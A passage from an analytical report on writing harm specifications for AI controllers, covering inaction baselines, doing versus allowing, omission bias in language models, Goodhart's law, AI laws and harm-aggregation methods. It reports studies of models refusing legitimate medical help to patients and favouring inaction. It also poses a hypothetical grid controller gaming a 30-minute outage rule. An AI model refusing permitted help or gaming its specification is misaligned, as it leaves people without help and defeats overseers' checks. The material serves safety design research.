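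The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In the experiments, agents using this baseline neither interfered nor put the vase back. But on its own the baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt and it breaks later, the baseline already includes the vase on the belt, so the breakage isn't counted as an effect of the agent's action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without each action and compare the two.

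Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this repair is incomplete. In their example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They recommended going back to measuring from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close it. But putting the vase back on the belt is also a way of returning to that baseline, so a designer who wants the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back must also specify which of the agent's effects were good.

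The same problem can arise on the grid. Suppose the controller sells the region's reserve power to a neighbour at noon, then a line fails at six and the region blacks out. Standing by through the blackout counts as harmless if the baseline is doing nothing from six onward, but the sale counts as causing the blackout if the baseline is doing nothing from noon onward. A verifier that checks one decision at a time will miss the harm from the sale unless its check at noon covers at least the next six hours.

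### Systems that cannot safely do nothing

Both inaction baselines assume that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. For the grid controller, it could mean sending no commands, keeping the last settings, or shutting down and calling the operators. It could also mean that nobody ever installed the controller, in which case the baseline is how people run the grid without it.

Even when it is clear what "doing nothing" means, it can be so dangerous that it is useless as a baseline for comparison. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. An agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. By the same logic, a controller that brakes hard enough at every bend to bruise the passengers could meet a specification that uses this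 baseline. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues explain that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe, and they leave the choice of baseline to future work.

Nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use, so Dalrymple and colleagues want it to have a backup, like the grid controller's, that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup has to satisfy only a smaller core specification, but it must do so under weaker assumptions about the surroundings, because it takes over when the main world model is in doubt.

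For this to work, the backup must be able to reach a safe state in the time available from any situation in which it might take over. Bob's car in the previous section failed this test because Bob, its backup, had ten seconds to take over and the collision was eight seconds away. The main controller therefore needs an extra rule against entering any state from which the backup cannot recover. At highway speed, this rule limits how closely the car may follow the one in front.

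A power grid has no safe state comparable to a car stopped at the roadside, because switching the grid off causes the harm the controller is meant to prevent. A backup controller has to keep the grid running in some simpler way, perhaps by disconnecting districts in a fixed order. Somebody must decide in advance which districts lose power first.

The reference action could also be handing over to the backup instead of doing nothing. This would be better defined, since engineers can simulate what the backup would do. But a company with a worse backup would face a more lenient rule.

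### Is doing harm worse than allowing it?

A do-nothing reference would have a moral basis if doing harm is worse than allowing it, as many philosophers think. In *Killing and Letting Die*, an essay from the 1980s, Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from drowning. In one version, they leave behind another person who will die without their help. In the other, that person is trapped on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over them. Most people think the rescuers may carry on in the first case but not in the second, although one person dies and five live in both. Foot's explanation is that driving over the trapped person starts a fatal sequence of events, while leaving someone behind allows an existing one to continue, and that people have a stronger right not to be interfered with than to be helped.

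Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), tried to explain why that right should be stronger. If others could injure you whenever it did more good overall, your body would in effect belong to everyone. Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), also considers the person who could help. If allowing harm were as bad as doing it, anyone in need would have a claim on your time, money and even your body. So people need both protection from harm by others and some freedom not to help.

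Jonathan Bennett argued in *The Act Itself* (1995) that the distinction between making something happen and letting it happen has no moral weight of its own. In his analysis, you make something happen if most of the other ways you could have moved would have avoided it, and you let it happen if most of them would not. He saw no reason why a count of possible movements should matter morally. The count can also classify keeping still as doing harm. In one of his examples, metallic dust settles and closes an electric circuit because a man keeps still, when almost any movement would have stirred the dust and kept the circuit open. This objection is a particular problem for definitions that measure the harm done by software against a baseline of doing nothing, because sending no command is just one of many possible outputs.

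Even if Foot, Quinn and Woollard are right about people, only part of their argument applies to a grid controller. The patient in the district has the same claim not to be sacrificed whether a human or a machine cuts her power. But the controller has no life of its own for a duty to help to take over. Its job is also to prevent blackouts, which puts it in the position of a lifeguard, who cannot excuse a drowning by saying he only allowed it, because he took the job and the swimmers relied on him. The controller has also replaced operators who would have acted, so if it fails to act, the region is less safe than it was with them.

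Quinn discussed a similar case, in which a train on automatic control is speeding to rescue five people and a man is trapped on the track. The driver could brake but lets the train run on. Quinn counted this as doing harm, because the driver wants the train to keep moving so that it reaches the five. By that reasoning, people who leave an automatic controller running for what it achieves cannot say they merely allowed the harm it does along the way.

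A duty to protect does not remove every limit on doing harm. A surgeon has a duty to five dying patients but may not take a sixth person's organs to save them. The grid case is less clear, because the controller owes power to all 100 patients and would cut off one to keep supplying the rest. That seems closer to a lifeguard choosing which swimmers to reach than to a surgeon taking organs, which makes disconnecting the district easier to defend.

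A specification for a protective system therefore needs a limit on blackouts, whatever their cause, as well as any limit on harm relative to a reference action. The hospital rule in the first section is a limit on blackouts, since it counts every long outage. But the two limits can conflict. If the controller can only stand by or disconnect the patient's district, standing by violates the blackout limit and disconnecting violates the harm limit, so people have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

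### Omission bias in language models

In psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions. Under ARIA's original plan, AI assistants would help experts write specifications, so any preference for inaction in the assistants could influence the choice of reference action.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, who gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 people in the United States and to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models endorsed doing nothing more often than the people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. The researchers then compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found a strong omission bias in the one trained as a chatbot, but not in the one without that training. This suggests that the training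 meant to make chatbots behave well may have produced the bias.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is ready to kill it to end its pain. One version asks whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and the other asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second, so it favours inaction whatever the outcome. The rate of such answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family, with 11% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 49% for one with 8 billion.

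These rates overstate how common the bias is in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues picked cases on which AI-simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on those cases but 12% on the ones they left out. A model with a low rate can also have the opposite bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to intervene in both versions 23% of the time. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average, while asking them to answer first and then argue against their answer increased it.

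In this test, the answer "no" always means inaction, so a model that simply favours the word "no" would appear to favour inaction. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that this is a serious concern. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models, separately varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias towards "no" of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, of which 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position. It showed no clear preference for rejecting the proposal. When models answered in free text, two AI judges agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored, so researchers could measure omission bias without yes-or-no questions.

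Models do not always favour inaction. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 all judged it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. But the trolley problem is very well known, and judging an action permissible is weaker than choosing it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses a case closer to an AI agent's work, in which following an approval rule would let an absent third party suffer a loss. Llama 3.1 mostly favoured breaking the rule openly to prevent the loss. With deliberation, it was about 7 percentage points more likely to contact the approver instead, although the reply would come too late to prevent the loss.

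*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests models on 60 clinical scenarios in which a cautious answer could leave someone in danger, and scores harm from bad advice separately from harm from missing advice. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of an anti-anxiety drug left, cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one all five times when the request came from a psychiatrist. Across the five models that Gringras could compare, answers to patients scored 0.38 points higher for harm from missing advice than answers to doctors, on a scale from 0 to 4.

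That figure comes from a version of Claude Opus used as the grader, and a second AI grader put the gap at 0.22. The graders disagreed even more about whether an omission was harmful. The second grader found no harm by omission in 477 of the 551 responses where the first had found some. Two physicians who used the second grader's scoring rules agreed with it at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras therefore attributes the disagreement to the rules, under which a refusal that refers the patient to usable help can score no more than 1 out of 4.

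## Which harms a specification covers and which it leaves out

The hospital rule does not cover patients at home, so a controller could cut power for a day to all 100 who rely on powered equipment, and its proof would still hold. A better verifier would not protect them, because it would still check only what the specification covers. Someone has to add these patients to the specification or write a rule broad enough to cover people nobody thought of.

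### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column adds what people would still have to judge.

| Level | Specification | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everything, with nothing for a verifier to check |
| 1 | A pool of human judges rates the system by intuition | Each case, and who sits in the pool |
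| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | The wording, and whether to trust the AI's reading of it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to express | Which properties to include |
| 4 | Logical rules whose terms a neural network has learned from examples | Which examples to use, and how to label them |
| 5 | Rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which humans audit | Whether each part means what it should, and whether any part is missing |
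| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | What "comprehensive" includes |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context | Whose wants count when they conflict |

The hospital rule is at level 3. It leaves gaps, but they are easy to find because the rule plainly covers only hospitals.

At level 4 the gaps are harder to see. A rule may limit the probability of injuring a patient, but a neural network decides what counts as an injured patient. If all its training examples came from hospital wards, the network may not recognise an injury at home, and the proof covers only the injuries it recognises. More data may not fix this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data cannot identify a single set of preferences. For example, the records of grid operators who have never cut off a hospital would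 look the same whether the operators cared about the patients or were honouring a contract.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make specifications easier to write, for example by finding cases where two drafts give different answers. That would help an auditor at level 5, who would otherwise have to imagine such cases. The auditor would still have to decide which answer is right.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

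In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David Dalrymple suggested that a specification could leave out most of what people value and still prevent a catastrophe. He called this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). He now describes the proposed architecture as largely outdated by his ARIA thesis, but the thesis's example specification still limits harm without trying to describe a good future.

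The hypothesis concerns trajectories, meaning finite courses of events in the world model. It holds that there is a set of features, all understandable to humans, that each give a trajectory a score of 0 or less. The set must meet two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** if every score is near 0, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably survive.
- **Feasibility:** with technology within reach, a system can very probably keep every score at 0.

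One feature might be minus the number of people killed by engineered viruses, which can never rise above 0.

Kolly and Segerie write in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) that a specification might protect humanity without containing a theory of the good life. They compare this to protecting your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, which doesn't require understanding music.

Dalrymple expected to find a property Q that follows from everything humanity would endorse after ideal reflection and that implies the AI does not kill everyone. The gap between these two conditions is enormous, so he found it plausible that a simple property lies between them. He also appealed to the history of law, where increasingly formal bright lines around definitely bad things seem to have done much to reduce those things.

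His main candidate for Q was a formal account of boundaries, based on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. It represents a boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. For a person, these would include the skin and the senses. An AI would have to avoid crossing such boundaries. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, a forum post that Dalrymple endorsed, argues that this could work without the AI valuing humans for their own sake.

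Boundaries also determine which deaths a specification covers. In a passage quoted in *Safety First*, a forum post that defends the hypothesis, Dalrymple expects a system of this kind to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. A bullet or a virus crosses the body's boundary from outside, whereas a tumour grows inside it, so the system would have to cross the boundary itself to intervene. This limit is reasonable for a stopgap against extinction, though people with cancer might object to it.

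Each new prohibition makes the list more likely to be sufficient but less likely to be feasible, since a system with enough prohibitions can do nothing useful. Dalrymple's list was longer than the decibel analogy suggests, because he also wanted Q to guarantee some minimum of good things, such as everyone's access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. An AI could violate that guarantee by putting one shopkeeper out of business, if the shopkeeper could then no longer maintain their previous standard of living.

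The analogy also makes the hypothesis look more plausible than it is, because doctors already know what damages hearing and can measure it with a single meter. Nobody has a comparable meter for a society. The problem gets worse over time. *Safety First* repeats a warning that Dalrymple was optimistic about a few weeks of safety while people looked for something better, and that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet in the 2022 plan he suggested that the founders might let the top-level system run for "some number of decades".

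Dalrymple has also come to think that some AI systems are already aligned enough to collaborate with, according to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*. If he is right, there is less need for a list of prohibitions that works regardless of the AI's goals, though people would need another way to know which systems to trust.

### Proxies under pressure

The length of a power cut is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the harm people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

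The hospital rule allows any power cut of up to 30 minutes. With human operators, the rule is a decent proxy for injuries, because long cuts injure more people than short ones and nobody arranges cuts to fit the rule. But suppose the controller is trying to save money and finds that the cheapest plan is to cut off a hospital for 29 minutes, reconnect it for one, and repeat this all night. This plan satisfies the rule but leaves the patients with almost no power.

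A specification that a system can fully satisfy was supposed to relieve this pressure, and it partly does, since the controller gains nothing by making cuts shorter than the rule requires. But the controller still has a reason to lower costs, and the cheapest plan will often only just satisfy the rule. This pushes the controller toward the rule's limit, where the proxy is least reliable.

One remedy is a conservative rule, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. The grid's designers could limit a hospital's total time without power in any week to 30 minutes, which would stop the trick but would also forbid some harmless maintenance. Dalrymple and colleagues mention much stricter versions, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world, but a grid controller that met this requirement could not do its job.

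Another option is to forbid an AI from giving advice it believes is harmful, which would avoid having to predict the consequences. The verifier would then need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider that difficult for black-box models.

### Harms that cross no boundary

Dalrymple and colleagues list unfair treatment of groups, invasion of privacy, mass surveillance and the centralisation of power among the risks of AI. These harms are harder to list as prohibited events than a death or a blackout is.

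Loss of autonomy may be the hardest harm to specify. A rule about boundaries can't distinguish a lie from a good lesson, because both reach a person through the eyes and ears. A commenter on Nora Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Answering that would require separating persuasion from manipulation, which people have trouble doing even for advertisements.

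Power can become concentrated without any event that would break a rule. Suppose every ministry in a country adopts the same AI adviser because its advice is good, and after ten years no official can do the work without it. Every step was voluntary and nobody was injured. A specification could limit how many ministries depend on one system, but somebody would have to choose the number, and the ministries would probably object that they are better off with the adviser.

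A specification can cover unfairness. If a controller always disconnects the same poor district, no single decision looks unusual, but the specification can limit how often the district is disconnected in a year. Another rule might require the controller to treat the district as it would if the district were rich. To check this, the verifier has to compare two possible runs of the system. Computer scientists call such conditions hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow them in specifications. A controller that disconnects the poor district first only because it has the oldest cables could meet the second rule and break the first, so the designers have to decide which kind of fairness they mean.

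A specification over finite trajectories does not count harms that occur after the trajectories end, unless the designers add a rule about the state in which the system must leave the world.

### What can be specified at all

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that broad specifications are possible for the threats people worry about most. His example is the proposal to keep the risk from a DNA synthesis machine below a set bound. Proving this would require a full specification of what counts as harm, and a sequence can do harm in several ways, for example as the genome of a new virus or through insertion into a human cell. It would also require predicting the sequence's effects on a body over years. By comparison, a 2022 simulation that Dickson cites covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the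 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likened the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Misinformation is hard to define, and no simulation would solve that problem. As Dickson notes, a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a rule against false content would miss it.

Dickson's third example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs in its onboard software would not cause a failure. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions.

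A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he had attacked a claim broader than the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of sequences but no simulated body. The reply is right about the listed pathogens. But much of Dickson's point still holds, because the machine may still make a dangerous unlisted virus, which is the kind an AI designing new viruses would be looking for.

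This is a reason to define harm separately for each field, where experts know most of the ways things go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf for the view that the right specification depends on the domain and context of use. A car's specification might contain traffic rules and limits on physical injury. A specification for software might describe the intended functions and exclude security vulnerabilities, and one for automated medical research could limit how dangerous the molecules may be. ARIA's later turn to cybersecurity fits this view, since "no program may read outside its own memory" is far easier to specify than "harm nobody".

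Domain-specific definitions work less well for a general-purpose assistant, which may give medical advice one minute and write code the next. Such an assistant may still need a general definition of harm. Even in a narrow domain, the experts who write the definition tend to know their own field's accidents best. A grid engineer, for example, will think of overloaded lines before a patient whose home ventilator loses power.

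### Where lawmakers have drawn the line

Legislators also have to choose which AI harms a law should cover, and three American states have adopted nearly the same definition of "catastrophic risk". It appears in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and in the amended version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed with SB 315, whose definition is virtually identical, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

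The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
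- evade the control of its developer or user.

The minimum number of victims has fallen. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly reported it as more than 100 in an earlier draft of SB 53. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original act set it at 100 or more. An accident with 70 deaths would have been below the minimum in both earlier texts but would meet it now.

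New York and Illinois also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which have a much lower threshold. One death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a "serious incident" more by the resulting harm than by how the AI caused it. The term covers any malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Illegal discrimination can therefore count even if nobody is hurt.

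| Legal category | Would count | Would fall just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | 51 people seriously injured by a chemical weapon built with a model's expert help | 50 people killed by the same weapon, or 40 killed in each of ten separate attacks |
| Critical safety incident (New York, Illinois) | One person injured because a developer lost control of a model | One person killed by bad medical advice from a model under full control |
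| Serious incident (European Union) | One person killed by that medical advice | A day-long blackout that does no serious harm and that engineers fully reverse |

The list of three kinds of conduct excludes more victims than the 50-person threshold does. If a frontier model running a hospital's drug orders killed 200 patients by mistake, that would probably not count as a catastrophe in any of the three states, because the mistake would not involve a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control. New York and Illinois also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, such as military or surveillance programmes, and New York excludes losses in share value. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 is aimed more at catastrophe than at bias, misinformation or privacy.

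None of these definitions works as a safety specification by itself. The state laws give no probability for a "material" risk, and they mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents. Lawmakers can also leave harms out because other laws still apply, as New York's legislature states in the RAISE Act. For example, the family of a patient killed by bad advice may still be able to sue. But once a controller passes verification, no rules beyond its specification constrain it unless its designers add them.

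## Hard limits or weighted costs for different kinds of harm

A grid specification that covers patients at home as well as hospitals has to account for several harms, and reducing one often increases another. Keeping the patients' power on may cost money, leave other homes without power or require private data. Designers can weight and sum the harms, set a separate limit on each, rank them strictly, or rank some and leave the rest unranked. These methods can lead to different actions given the same facts.

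### One grid problem solved four ways

Suppose a small region is choosing among four plans for evenings when electricity runs short. The rotation plan disconnects whole districts in turn. The smart-meter plan reads the electricity use of 10,000 homes minute by minute so the controller can identify homes with medical equipment and keep them supplied, but the readings also reveal when people are out. The factory plan pays factories to shut down first. The battery plan also pays factories to shut down first, and it rents a backup battery for every patient at home.

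| Plan | Deaths per 100,000 years | Injuries per 100,000 years | Home-hours without power per year | Homes monitored | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 4 | 40 | 20,000 | 0 | £0 |
| Smart meters | 2 | 20 | 5,000 | 10,000 | £50,000 |
| Factories | 2 | 20 | 10,000 | 0 | £100,000 |
| Factories and batteries | 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | £500,000 |

A weighted sum gives every harm a price. If h<sub>i</sub>(π) is the expected yearly amount of harm i under plan π, and w<sub>i</sub> is its weight, the best plan is the one with the lowest Σ w<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>(π). Suppose the weights are £2 million for a death, £200,000 for an injury, £5 per home for an hour without power, and £1 per home for a year of monitoring. The smart-meter plan then has the lowest total, at £85,080, compared with £100,160 for rotation, £150,080 for the factories and £550,040 for batteries. But if the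 weight for monitoring rises to £3 per home, rotation has the lowest total. It also has the most expected deaths, but deaths are so rare here that they add only £80 to its total.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the harms separate. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action changes the state of the world with known probabilities and earns a reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form with limits added:

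maximise J(π) subject to J<sub>i</sub>(π) ≤ d<sub>i</sub> for every harm i,

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J<sub>i</sub>(π) is its expected total of harm i, and d<sub>i</sub> is the limit. Let the reward be money saved, and let the limits be 2 deaths and 20 injuries per 100,000 years, 12,000 home-hours without power a year, and no monitoring. The factory plan wins because it is the cheapest plan within all the limits.

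The best policy under such limits may be to choose at random. If the limit on deaths were 1.5, the region could toss a coin each year to decide whether to rent the batteries. That would meet the limit on average, at an average cost of £300,000 a year, but in about half the years the patients would have no batteries. If the limit had to hold every year, the region would have to rent the batteries every year, at £500,000 a year.

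A strict order of priority, also called a lexicographic order, selects the plan with the fewest deaths and considers the next harm only if plans tie exactly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) writes this as lex min (R(x), C(x)), where R is risk and C is cost. In the grid example, this order selects the battery plan, and would do so even if the batteries cost £500 million.

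*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed the rulebook, which needs only a partial order over its rules. Each rule r assigns each outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0 that measures how badly x violates it. Outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which x does better. Suppose deaths rank above injuries, injuries above both lost power and privacy, and those two above money, but nobody has ranked lost power against privacy. The battery plan wins again because it does best on the top rule, the one on deaths.

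*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold γ and counts only the risk above it, max{ρ − γ, 0}, so that lower rules can still affect the choice. Here ρ measures the risk of violating the rule, such as the average violation or the average over the worst cases. With thresholds of 2 deaths and 20 injuries, every plan except rotation ties on the top two rules. The factory plan now beats the battery plan, because the two are equal on lost power and privacy and the factory plan is cheaper. But it does not beat the smart-meter plan, which halves the time without power but monitors 10,000 homes. The rulebook rules out neither of these two plans, so somebody has to choose between them.

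### The price inside a limit

A limit on deaths implies a price on a life, even if it seems to avoid setting one. Tightening the limit from 2 to 1 expected deaths per 100,000 years would require the region to rent the batteries for £400,000 a year. Over 100,000 years, the region would spend £40 billion to avoid one expected death.

The same price appears in the standard method for solving the constrained problem, which moves the limits into the objective:

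L(π, λ) = J(π) + Σ λ<sub>i</sub>(d<sub>i</sub> − J<sub>i</sub>(π)).

Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier λ<sub>i</sub> as the "price" of violating limit i. At the optimum, it equals the reward gained by loosening that limit by one unit, which economists call the shadow price (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The price is zero for a limit that the best plan would meet anyway, such as the 12,000 home-hours on this grid. For the battery plan to beat the factory plan in the weighted sum, a death would have to be weighted at about £40 billion. A regulator who sets the limit at 1 therefore makes the same choice as one who values a life at that amount, perhaps without knowing it.

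British government departments value preventing a death at about £2 million, and the US Department of Transportation uses about $13 million. These figures are meant to reflect what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not the worth of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

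The British figure goes back to a survey of 167 people in the late 1990s. Researchers asked them what they would pay to avoid an injury and what risk of death they would accept in a treatment for it, then combined the answers. The American figure is based mainly on the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs.

Both methods have well-known weaknesses. Survey respondents often offer about the same amount for a large reduction in risk as for a small one, so the estimated value of a life depends on the size of the reduction they are asked about. Wage studies assume that workers know the risks and could have taken a safer job. In 2015 Philip Thomas and Ian Vaughan argued that the British survey could not support the official figure, and members of the original team defended it. Survey respondents are also asked what they would pay for their own safety, whereas on the grid all customers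 pay and patients bear most of the risk.

These criticisms could justify a figure several times higher than the official British value, but £40 billion is 20,000 times higher. Even if the limit is meant to protect a right rather than put a value on life, as a regulator could argue, the money still has other uses. If other safety measures prevent one death per £2 million, spending £400,000 a year on them would prevent one death every five years.

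### Strict priority and tiny risks

Economists usually represent preferences by giving each option a single number, called its utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this works for choices under risk if the preferences satisfy four axioms. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without this axiom, preferences can still be represented by giving each option a list of numbers, where later numbers matter only when all earlier ones are tied.

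Shakerinava and colleagues drop the continuity axiom for one unsafe outcome. Their "Safety First" axiom makes any gamble with a chance of that outcome, however small, worse than every safe alternative. They prove that under strict priorities a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, which is not always true of constrained problems.

But the axiom also means that the smallest difference in risk outweighs everything else. The region would have to spend its whole budget to avoid one death in a trillion years, and it would consider privacy or money only when two plans had exactly the same risk, which almost never happens with estimated probabilities. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only goals that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) nevertheless built machine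 learning algorithms for the method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and used them to impose safety constraints.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Dalrymple and colleagues choose a rulebook as the specification for a self-driving car, partly because each rule can take the form that suits it, such as a cost function or a logical formula. Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for cars at the company nuTonomy. They don't rule out any outcome completely, because a car must still do something when every option is bad. Instead, their rules measure how bad a violation is. For example, a rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car slows down as much as possible before a collision it can't avoid.

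In one of their experiments, the ranking determines which vehicle a car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards it, and it cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane and hits the vehicle there, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If collisions in which the car would be at fault rank as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle on the wrong side of the road, which avoids blame but makes the collision faster. A manufacturer might prefer the second ranking for legal reasons, but the car's passengers might not.

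Censi and colleagues say engineers should not choose such priorities. They want national and global regulations to set the rules on safety and liability after an informed public debate, and manufacturers to decide the rest. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

A single order of priorities may not work for all situations either. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, the priorities depend on context. For an ambulance on duty, making progress may take priority over keeping to its side of the road, and a car with weak brakes has to give more priority to keeping its distance.

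Developers also have to fill in what the regulations leave open. nuTonomy's planner needed a complete order, so its developers added priorities until every pair of rules was ranked. They could also merge rules of equal rank by adding them with positive weights, so a rulebook can still contain a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) also completes the order before searching for the best policy. This is valid because a policy that is best under the completed order is also best under the original. But in the grid example, ranking privacy above lost power leads to choosing the factories, while ranking lost power above privacy leads to choosing the smart meters. Both choices respect the original rulebook, so whoever completes the order decides whether the region monitors 10,000 homes.

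### Values without a common scale

A rulebook may leave privacy and lost power unranked because nobody has ranked them yet, or because neither is more important. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that some values have no common measure. He called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. One test is to improve one option slightly. If a career in law and a career as a clarinettist were equally good, a small pay rise for lawyers would make law the better choice. Many people would still not consider it better, which suggests that the careers were not equal. Similarly, people undecided between the factories and the smart meters may remain undecided if the factory option becomes £1,000 cheaper.

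Ruth Chang accepts cases like these but thinks the options are still comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She points out that a terrible painter is clearly a worse artist than Mozart, although painting and music are very different. It would be odd if a series of small improvements to the painter made comparison impossible.

A plain rulebook cannot express Chang's view. Suppose one plan monitors every home in the country to save one home a minute without power, and another monitors nobody but is otherwise equal. If the rulebook leaves privacy and lost power unranked, it does not rank the first plan as worse. Thresholds help only if somebody has set one that the monitoring exceeds and the power cut does not. A weighted sum handles this extreme case easily, but it also gives a precise answer in close cases where people may see no right answer.

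Raz also thought that refusing certain trades is part of valuing something, as when someone is insulted by an offer of money to spend a month away from their spouse. That may explain why people object to pricing lives, but it doesn't settle whether the region should rent the batteries.

Robert Nozick gave a different reason to refuse trades in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he distinguished goals from side constraints. A person whose goal is to minimise murders may commit one to prevent two, but a side constraint against murder forbids this regardless of what it would prevent. The limits in a constrained decision process are not side constraints in Nozick's sense. A limit on expected deaths would let the controller knowingly cut off a patient on a ventilator, as long as the expected total stayed under the limit. To rule that out, designers would need a rule about the act itself,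 such as "never disconnect a home with a running ventilator".

### When small risks add up to a forbidden one

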